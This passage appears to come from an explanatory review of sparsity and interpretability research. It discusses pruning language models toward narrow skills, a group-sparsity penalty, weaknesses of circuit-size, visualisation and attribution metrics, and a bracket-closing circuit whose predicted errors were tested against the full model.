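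Broader skills are harder to isolate in a subset of neurons. *On the creation of narrow AI* describes an attempt to reduce Llama-3.2-1B to a model that only predicts Python code. The researchers removed the parts with the lowest gradient scores on Python and then trained the rest further. After a moderate amount of this training, removing random parts instead worked about as well. If Python depended on its own set of neurons and the scores had found them, random pruning should have done worse. But the extra training weakens this evidence, because it lets the remaining neurons take over what the removed ones did.

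In small networks that had learned several artificial subtasks, the same researchers could separate the skills by changing the weights. They trained further on one subtask with the penalty

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. This penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero. The researchers could then prune more of the network, and brief retraining on the subtask they had kept no longer brought back any of the other subtask. This is useful for removing a skill, but it creates a separation that the original network didn't have, so it can't reveal how that network worked.

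### What counts as interpretable

Much of the disagreement about sparsity comes from different measures of interpretability. Circuit size is the easiest to compute, but Gao and colleagues call it only a proxy. They checked this proxy by spending about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. A small circuit may still contain nodes that nobody can describe, and the number of edges depends on how many weights the network starts with.

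Clear feature visualisations and similar-looking top images show that a person can recognise what activates a unit most, but they don't show what else the unit responds to or whether its activity matters. Von Rad and Seuffert found that networks with chance-level accuracy can have units with very consistent top images. Coherence scores have the same weakness, and in *DUNE*'s tests they sometimes conflicted with the predictability scores.

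A score may even improve because the network has become worse. Attribution maps mark the pixels that matter to a prediction, and a common test deletes those pixels first and counts a faster fall in confidence as a sign of a better map. Zhang's pruned models did better on this test, but only because they lost confidence when any pixels were missing. The maps' advantage over deleting pixels in random order fell from 0.18 in the original model to 0.01 in a model with 90% of its weights removed.

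Predicting the full network's behaviour on new inputs is a harder test to pass by accident. Gao and colleagues used a circuit that determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. If the same two brackets appear in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05 and the model should wrongly close only one.

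The full model did make this mistake on long lists. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite error, again as expected from the circuit. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But success on one mechanism doesn't show that the whole circuit diagram is complete. Gao and colleagues left 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons out of their description of this circuit.

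The same kind of test would work for a filter in an image network. The 13-kernel AlexNet circuit suggests that its filter mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre. A researcher could draw dots in other colours and positions, predict the filter's response to each from the circuit, and then measure the response in the full network.
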